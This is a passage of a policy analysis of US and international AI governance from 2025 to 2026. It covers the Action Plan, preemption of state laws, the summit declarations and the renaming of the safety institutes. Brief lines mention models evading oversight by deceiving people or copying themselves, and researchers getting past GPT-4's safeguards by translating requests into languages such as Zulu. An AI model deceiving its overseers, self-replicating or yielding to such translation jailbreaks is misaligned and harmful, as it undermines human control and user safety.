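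The third premise is the strongest as a warning. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up, so it makes sense to ask who benefits when a large company requests regulation. The premise is less accurate as a description of AI companies, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as California largely did in SB 53.

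Large companies and their investors can gain from weak rules too. When a draft order against state AI laws leaked in November 2025, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology said its purpose was to give "tech billionaire buddies and corporations a free pass" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had urged Trump to restrict state regulation and celebrated when he did. Politicians should be about as suspicious of an investor's request to remove rules as they are of a company's request to add them.

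The fourth premise is partly obvious, because nobody can train frontier models without chips and electricity. The R Street Institute added a geopolitical reason to hurry, arguing that authoritarian governments would fill the gap if regulation crippled Western companies. But building and safety testing mostly need different people, and testing costs much less, so a country can do both. Leading in AI also requires people and businesses to use it, and five months after the speech, the White House listed distrust as one reason they were slow to adopt it.

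### The AI Action Plan

The policy Vance described had already begun. In Executive Order 14179, signed 19 days before the speech, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for "global AI dominance". The order also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025), a point Vance repeated when he spoke about content.

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a copy titled *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). To reduce red tape, the plan first recommends that agencies repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, review earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations of AI companies, and consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related funding. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its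 risk management framework.

The White House wrote that Biden's 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". By choosing "foreshadowed", it partly conceded that the burden lay in rules Biden had not yet made.

The same plan contains a lot of safety work:

| Subject | What the White House recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws |
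| Evaluations | Guides for agencies that test AI systems, research on how to measure them, meetings at least twice a year, and realistic test sites |
| Frontier models and national security | Tests, together with developers, for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; checks for backdoors in foreign models |
| Biosecurity | A requirement that federally funded institutions use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers |
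| Secure design | A standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies |
| Incident response | AI failures included in the government's plans for cyber emergencies |

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally and why it gives a particular answer. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when given hostile or unusual inputs. Both were standard topics in AI safety research long before 2025. CAISI, which leads much of the evaluation work, is the former US AISI.

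The White House justified this work by its usefulness. It wrote that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other areas "where lives are at stake". Better interpretability would therefore let the government use AI more. This is more credible than most claims that safety work helps adoption, because generals have an obvious reason to avoid a system that nobody can predict.

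The plan also suggests more broadly that standards can enable adoption. The White House wrote that the bottleneck was often slow adoption rather than a lack of good models. Healthcare and other critical sectors were especially slow, partly because of "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk. This resembles the argument in Michelle Donelan's 2023 UK white paper. It fits badly with Vance's speech, because a hospital that hesitates for lack of risk standards needs someone to work on safety. The White House also blamed complex regulation, so it could reasonably want both fewer rules and better standards.

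Reactions to these provisions varied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes several of them as forward-thinking policies that increase oversight and reduce risk, but warns that restricting states' funding could deepen partisan divides. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lists interpretability among the gaps that may require more federal involvement. This criticism is a little unfair, since the federal plan has a heading on interpretability. It is stronger as a complaint that the government would fund research while leaving developers free to release models they do not understand.

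McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025) calls the plan's goals nonbinding. Frontier models were to be tested "in partnership with" developers, who could presumably decline. The main exception is biosecurity, where the White House wanted enforcement instead of voluntary promises. This requirement, the plan's toughest on safety, applied to people who buy DNA, not to AI developers. Biden had already attached a similar condition to research funding in 2023.

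### The failed moratorium on state laws

The White House wrote in the Action Plan that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Shortly before, Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, through a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. Senators tied a version of this moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

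Republican lawmakers tried again in the autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes criticism from both parties and some governors.

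A moratorium is hard to defend because it removes state rules without replacing them with federal ones, whereas ordinary preemption at least gives companies and the public a national rule. The White House later addressed this problem by calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", though for some time no such standard existed.

### Executive Order 14365

On 19 November 2025 the administration circulated a six-page draft order against state AI laws. According to Hendrix, the draft criticised recent laws in California and Colorado and blamed them on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". This repeated Vance's third premise, but as an accusation against particular states.

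Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December. The text (Federal Register, 2025) gives three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups; some states force developers to build "ideological bias" into models; and some state laws in effect regulate companies in other states. The only law it names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false results.

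The first reason is the strongest, because a start-up that sells hiring software in all 50 states could face conflicting definitions, deadlines and audits, and its costs would grow with each state even if every law were reasonable. The argument is weaker for frontier models, since only three states had laws on them by late 2026 and two of the three shared much of their text. The November draft also repeated a common industry complaint that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Mondaq's *President signs executive order to limit state regulation of artificial intelligence* responds that few if any of the proposals had become law or were likely to. That understates how many passed, because 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation* (2025), though most had nothing to do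 with frontier safety.

A president can't override a state law by order, so Trump told agencies to find other ways to do it:

| Method | What the order required | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | The department sued over Colorado's law |
| A list of "onerous" laws | Publication by the Commerce Department within 90 days | Not published or announced by 24 April 2026, six weeks late |
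| Broadband money | No "non-deployment" funds, the part not used to build networks, for states on the list | Needs the list first |
| Federal disclosure standard | A Federal Communications Commission proceeding on whether to adopt a standard that overrides state ones | The 90-day deadline starts when the list comes out |
| Consumer law | An FTC statement on when federal law overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | A proposed statement, on 1 July 2026 |
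| Legislation | Recommendations to Congress | Published on 20 March 2026 |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the delays raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had objected to the November draft, saying the president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made the same argument against the signed order, and EPIC later told the FTC that the agency lacked that authority too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

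A federal threat can change a state's behaviour without a court ruling, even though the critics are right about the president's power. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any judge had decided the suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The new law relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law under pressure from business, so federal pressure only partly explains the change.

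The effect on other states is also unclear. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that the threat of preemption may have contributed to the drop, but finds no dramatic fall in the total number of laws. States that wanted frontier laws went ahead. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois followed in 2026.

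### The March 2026 recommendations

The order required the White House to draft a national policy for Congress. The resulting framework, reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), has seven sections, the first on protecting children. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the White House explicitly asks Congress to legislate in this framework, which it did not do in the Action Plan.

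The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also wanted three specific limits on states, so showing that compliance cost little would not always be enough to defend a law. States should not regulate AI development at all, it said, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. They should not punish developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. And they should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it.

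The White House proposed little to replace state frontier laws. It recommended that Congress make sure national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for potential concerns, including by consulting developers, but that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. It did not suggest requiring developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. EPIC called the document "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

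There is a good case for national rules on frontier development. A model trained in Texas and released in California can cause harm in Ohio, and the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons experts that no state can match. But these are reasons for a capable federal regulator, and the White House asked states to stop regulating frontier development without offering to take over that work. It wanted to rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead.

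Under the recommendations, Congress would also let states continue to enforce general laws against AI developers, including laws on fraud and consumer protection, and make their own decisions about zoning and how their agencies use AI. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would have a decent chance of surviving because it relies on general laws. SB 53 would probably fall because it regulates development, even though it mostly requires documents that OpenAI already writes.

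### Preemption in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a less one-sided exchange in a draft bill released on 4 June 2026. The bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

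The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone part of the larger proposal, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and its New York counterpart cover almost exactly these subjects. Depending on how a court read "new", the bill might spare existing state duties or override any that go beyond the federal ones.

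The July text preserves general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing. On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the bill that goes further and calls for "floor preemption". As with the federal minimum wage, state laws that protect people better than the federal one would stand, and weaker ones would be overridden.

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no preemption statute, and Democrats were about to take control of the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill was being rewritten to protect stronger state rules. Trump seems unlikely to welcome this change, because it would still allow 50 different laws, and his order called for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones".

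### Whether a light burden protected California

SB 53 is a good test of the light-burden claim because it required so little of developers. If a small burden protected a state law from federal attack, SB 53 should have been protected.

The White House seems to have given it little credit for this. Mondaq quotes the order as criticising a California law for "complex and burdensome disclosure" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. Those words are not in the order Trump signed and probably come from the November draft. They imply that even disclosure is too much to require if the risk is imaginary. Making the law cheaper would not have answered that objection, which is about whether the law has any point.

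Trump's main complaint about Colorado was that its law could make models give false results. He did not compare its costs with those of SB 53, California's lighter law, so the signed order's omission of California may not have been a reward for lighter regulation. ZwillGen, a law firm, still listed SB 53's transparency and incident-reporting duties among likely targets, and JD Supra's *March 2026* also counted SB 53 among the laws the order could affect.

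California's choice of transparency may even have created a new weakness. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A law that requires companies to publish documents is more vulnerable to both measures than one that makes them pay for damage, even though publishing usually costs companies much less.

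The exemptions show most clearly that the White House chose which state laws to spare by whether it supported their aims, not by how much they burdened companies. In both the December order and the March recommendations, it protected state child safety laws, and in March it also asked Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use. Age checks affect far more companies than SB 53 does, including small ones, and probably cost more in total.

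A light burden could still help California in court. The Institute for Law & AI explains that one of the task force's grounds for suing is the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can interfere with trade across their borders. In some of these cases, judges ask whether a law's burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, so SB 53's small cost would count in its favour. Judges also consider burden when reviewing some kinds of compulsory commercial disclosure.

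Under floor preemption, California would instead have to show that SB 53 was more protective than the federal law, so evidence of how little SB 53 required would hurt the state's case. The FRONTIER Act includes outside audits, which California dropped from SB 53 before passing it, so the state's law would fall below the federal floor on that point.

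## What the four AI summit declarations kept and dropped

Vance made his case against the focus on safety at the third of four international AI summits. Governments agreed on a joint text at each summit, first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, then in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. All four texts included some version of the enabling claim. But at Bletchley governments also warned of catastrophic harm, and by New Delhi the joint text no longer included the word "safe".

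The statement that governments signed at the Paris summit still has "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among its priorities. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* describes the summit as a turn from safety towards "action, opportunity, and accelerated innovation". This is a common account, and it fits the summit's agenda better than the statement.

| Text | Signatories | US, UK and China | Key adjectives | Severe risk | Main commitment |
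| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | All three | "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI that is "safe" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support a research network on frontier safety |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US and UK | "safe, innovative and inclusive" | Not mentioned | Support safety institutes and research |
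| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Not mentioned | A platform for public-interest AI |
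| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | All three | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Not mentioned | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |

### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". It covered both misuse and "unintended issues of control", and so both security and safety in the usual senses.

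The same text also recommends that countries consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach", in nearly the same words as the UK white paper of seven months earlier. It also makes a balance claim, that this approach would maximise the benefits of AI and take the risks into account. Innovation was therefore part of the summit series from the beginning. The text does not use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", even though Biden had signed his executive order two days before the summit opened.

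In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and added in an annex that safety is "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". Their declaration, included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024), doesn't mention catastrophic or severe harm. Read alone, it could suggest that governments had lost interest in the subject within six months.

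But the next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement more specific about danger than the Bletchley text. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China signed neither Seoul text, though it did sign in Paris (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

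The ministers also made the most checkable promise of any of the summits. They planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is firmer than what they had signed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as a natural place to agree on thresholds, but the Paris statement doesn't mention them.

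### The Paris agenda and the Paris text

France called its meeting the AI *Action* Summit and gave it five workstreams: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". Safety, which had filled the whole agenda at Bletchley, was now part of one workstream.

The organisers did not oppose all regulation. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, the head of the summit, Anne Bouverot, had called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and help with computing power for developing countries. She also wanted a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing, which went further than anything proposed in the Bletchley text. The French were mainly interested in who gets access to AI and who benefits from it.

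The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on this.

This wording already appears in a draft dated 7 February, three days before the summit, which the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It was therefore not a late concession or a reply to Vance, and it remained after the United States refused to sign.

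In Paris, governments dropped any description of what could go badly wrong. The only risk the statement mentions is to "information integrity", meaning roughly disinformation. Governments kept the word "safe", but nothing in the text shows that it once referred to bioweapons and loss of control.

A few weeks earlier, France and the UK had made a much stronger version of the enabling claim in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025): "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety: safety brings trust!" The popularity of chatbots had already disproved this claim as written.

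### Why the United States and the UK refused

The best available explanation for the American refusal is Vance's speech, in which he opposed foreign regulation of American companies and said he had come to talk about opportunity.

The UK gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The UK signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The United States objected to international AI governance in general, while the UK objected that the declaration did too little of it. Neither government cited the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" as its reason.

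The British complaint was accurate. The Paris statement has no thresholds and nothing on weapons, and a footnote in the draft limits it to civilian uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. But the complaint doesn't explain why Britain endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, which had even less on governance and only a few general remarks about security. The more obvious difference is that the United States signed the New Delhi text but not the Paris one. British ministers were also delaying their AI bill in February 2025, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, so a wish to avoid a public split with Washington probably played a part.

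Safety researchers were disappointed with the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a participant's account published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the AI safety community had expected respect for the process begun at Bletchley, and adds: "They were wrong." The participant also admits to having underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The critics were right about the substance. The declaration sounds friendly to their cause, but it replaces governments' earlier promise to work on risk thresholds with an adjective.

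### New Delhi drops "safe"

The New Delhi Declaration, published in full by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm". The signatories instead called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, which they described as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". This repeats the enabling claim, but uses "secure" and "robust" where the Paris text had used "safe".

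"Robust" covers some failures that involve no attacker, so the change of adjectives matters less for accidents than it might seem. But the word is a poor fit for the risk that a model works very well and helps someone build a weapon, or that it gets out of its developer's control. "Secure" could cover both risks, but the signatories wrote only that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important.

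Besides "safe", the New Delhi text omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the title of the Paris statement, as well as "ethical", "human rights" and any reference to the United Nations or the earlier summits. "Voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. The most likely explanation is that the drafters avoided anything that might stop the United States from signing. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026).

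If this explanation is right, the missing word is weak evidence that 90 governments had turned against safety, and better evidence that they were not prepared to insist on it strongly. Many of them, including France, India, China and Canada, had signed a call for "safe" AI a year earlier.

Published counts of the signatories differ, mainly because they were made on different dates. News reports on 21 February 2026 gave 86 countries. The Asia Group counted 89 signatories later that month, including international organisations. The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Some reports add to the confusion by calling all the signatories "countries".

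The Carnegie Endowment describes the summit series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to its "real-world impact". *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that each shift had its own cause, but that all of them moved away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. France wanted to talk about public-interest AI, the United States had changed presidents, and India wanted a summit about development. Because these causes were independent, the overall change was probably not planned.

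British officials adjusted their wording as well. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that an up-to-date, shared understanding of AI capabilities would "build trust" and "enable adoption". A year earlier, Britain and France had written in a joint foreword that safety brings trust. Narayan's version is easier to defend, because it doesn't imply that people refuse to use unsafe products.

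### The company commitments

Companies made promises in Seoul and New Delhi too, and these changed more than the declarations did.

In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires them to do roughly the following:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model, including before releasing it.
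2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.
3. Explain how they will keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. If they can't, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also repeated, in the same order, the eight commitments that the White House had obtained in July 2023, from red-teaming to using AI to address the world's greatest challenges.

The fourth step is stronger than anything in California's SB 53, which allows a company to release a dangerous model. But each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it published its reasons. A company could therefore keep the promise by choosing thresholds it did not expect to reach.

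The number of signatories later rose to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by late 2025, many months after the deadline. The other 12 had done so, a mediocre result given that most of these companies could have written a framework in a few weeks. SB 53 has since made a similar framework compulsory for large developers in California.

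In New Delhi, seven of the Seoul signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several Indian developers endorsed the two New Delhi Frontier AI *Impact* Commitments. By the next summit, which Switzerland is to host in Geneva in 2027, the companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI. They will also improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures. India's IT ministry said the usage data should help policymakers understand AI's effects on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

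Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments". The first is about economics, so the label doesn't fit it. The label fits the second a little better, because safeguards often work worse in languages with little training data. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Neither commitment involves thresholds, severe risks or a decision to hold back a model. The Seoul commitments still stand, since nobody withdrew them in New Delhi, but the companies added nothing to them.

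If companies break the usage data down by country and sector, it could supply some of the adoption figures that the enabling claim has always lacked. The Indian government did not mention this use. Countries differ in much more than their safety rules, which would complicate any comparison, but the data would still be better evidence than any of the four declarations offers.

### What counting words can show

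"Safe" and "safety" appear 15 times in the body of the Bletchley Declaration, 12 times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi text. These counts are easy to misread. The Seoul declaration is only about half as long as the Bletchley one, so it uses the words more often per sentence, but it does not mention severe harm. One of the six uses in the Paris statement is just part of the Bletchley summit's name.

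*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) warns of a similar problem with national AI strategies. Plotting how often a theme appears each year can mislead, partly because governments publish more strategies in some years than in others.

Most published content analyses cover documents other than the summit declarations. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) examines 13 texts published between 2018 and 2025 by bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO, none of them a summit declaration. A legal researcher coded six of the texts by hand, and software grouped related sentences from all 13 into topics. The hand coding produced 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six texts.

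They concluded that these bodies often use the same terminology but hold different values. They also found a widely shared expectation that AI's benefits will follow once protections are in place, which is close to the enabling claim. However, eight of the 13 texts came from the EU, so the results describe the EU better than the rest of the world.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what "safety" means in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They looked at which words appear within 15 words of it, and scored each pair with a standard formula:

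NPMI = ln[ p(x,y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of 15-word windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always occur together. The word that scored highest with "safety" was "health" in the EU (0.517) and "robustness" in the United States (0.383). In China, where one word covers both safety and security, it was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name.

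The European result is fairly solid, but the American one is not. "Robustness" occurs in 15 windows of the American texts, and 14 of those also contain "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, as the published counts suggest, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows, so one mention of "robustness" right next to "safety" would produce exactly these numbers. By the same arithmetic, the European result rests on at least 65 mentions of "health". One phrase in one document can't show what a government means by safety, but the broader conclusion may still be right, because the EU plainly treats AI more like a regulated product than the United States does.

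Guo and Zhang acknowledge a more general limit in that policy texts describe how officials intend to govern, and enforcement may look quite different. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of how African governments talk about AI, makes the same point about national strategies, which often promise more than a government can soon deliver. It also rejected automated topic analysis because its collection of 35 speeches and statements was too small and varied. The four summit declarations are a much smaller collection, so statistics would add little to a careful reading.

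Automated methods also have trouble with the distinction that matters here, between "safety and security" and "national security". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used several AI models to classify 883 policy documents, and the models' labels differed mainly over which of these two categories a document belonged in. A count of such labels over time could show a shift that comes partly from the choice of model.

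### Agreement or vagueness

Shared adjectives would be good evidence of agreement if governments refused to sign texts they disagreed with. Sometimes they do refuse, as the United States and the UK did with the Paris statement. The statement was not binding, so they must have seen some other disadvantage in signing it.

The signatories of the New Delhi declaration include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. These governments are unlikely to agree on what makes an AI system secure, or whom it should be secured against. They could all endorse "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI because the declaration defines none of the three words.

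A better measure of agreement is whether anyone could break the promise. Eight companies broke the one they made in Seoul, which was possible only because it named a document and a deadline. The ministers' plan for thresholds was looser, but people could still see in Paris that no thresholds had appeared. It is hard to think of anything a government could do to violate the New Delhi Declaration. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP, however, that its commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them with binding law (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

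A vague agreement can still be useful if it supports something specific. At Bletchley, governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and the resulting series of reports, led by Yoshua Bengio, has continued through every later summit. Narayan expected the New Delhi summit to showcase the 2026 edition, which still has "Safety" in its title and discusses the severe risks that the summit's declaration leaves out.

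## Why safety institutes were renamed for security, standards and measurement

Governments began removing "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies a year before they left "safe" out of the New Delhi Declaration. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025, the international network of these bodies replaced "Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". AISI kept most of its work and received more funding. CAISI continued to operate, but by the summer of 2026 it had lost two directors in four months and stopped publishing its evaluations.

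### The institutes under their first names

Both governments announced their institutes in the first days of November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. AISI's aim, according to its founding paper, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Its staff would test advanced models, do basic safety research and share what they learned, but would not regulate anyone. They planned to test for misuse, loss of control and harm to society, including biased outputs. A report from February 2024 discussed racial bias in image generators.

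The US AISI took on much of the technical work in Biden's executive order. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. That November, the US and UK institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how easily users could get past the model's safeguards.

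Officials had already tried to make "safety" sound good for business before they replaced the word, and neither government presented it as an obstacle to innovation. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 that safety breeds trust, trust speeds adoption and adoption leads to more innovation. The network also wrote in its 2024 mission statement of the need to "drive responsible innovation".

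### Kyle's reasons for "security"

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

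If the work was staying the same, the new name needed another justification, and ten days later Kyle (2025) offered one in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He wrote that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no survey.

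Kyle also told the committee that AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", because his department was dealing with those elsewhere. For bias, he pointed to the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are reliable, and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition with about £400,000 of government funding. That is less than 1 percent of what AISI now gets in a year.

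Freedom of speech is a stranger item on the list, since AISI had no programme on it. Kyle may have been thinking of the US government. At the same conference that day, Vance accused European governments of suppressing free speech. Ruling the subject out didn't require AISI to change its work, and it might have pleased the Americans, whose companies make most of the models AISI tests.

The exclusion of bias fits badly with ministers' claim that the renamed, revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". A hospital that hesitates to buy a diagnostic system is probably worried about wrong answers, perhaps for some groups of patients more than others, and is unlikely to be worried that somebody will use the system to make nerve gas. The claim has some basis, because a chemical attack with AI's help would certainly damage confidence, but AISI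 was giving up the kind of test that a buyer would find most useful.

Kyle still included loss of control. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". This extended "security" well beyond deliberate attacks and gave AISI's researchers a written justification for the work most at risk under a narrower reading of the word.

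### Lutnick's reasons for "standards and innovation"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American renaming on 3 June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline, a label British ministers had made popular two years earlier.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the US AISI had issued only voluntary guidance, so it had never imposed limits on developers.

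His list of tasks for CAISI is more informative than his complaint. Compared with Kyle's letter and press release, it looks like this:

| Subject | AISI, February 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Crime | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team that works with the Home Office | Not mentioned |
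| Loss of control | Risks from "the models themselves" | Not mentioned |
| Bias and free speech | Excluded | "Malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems |
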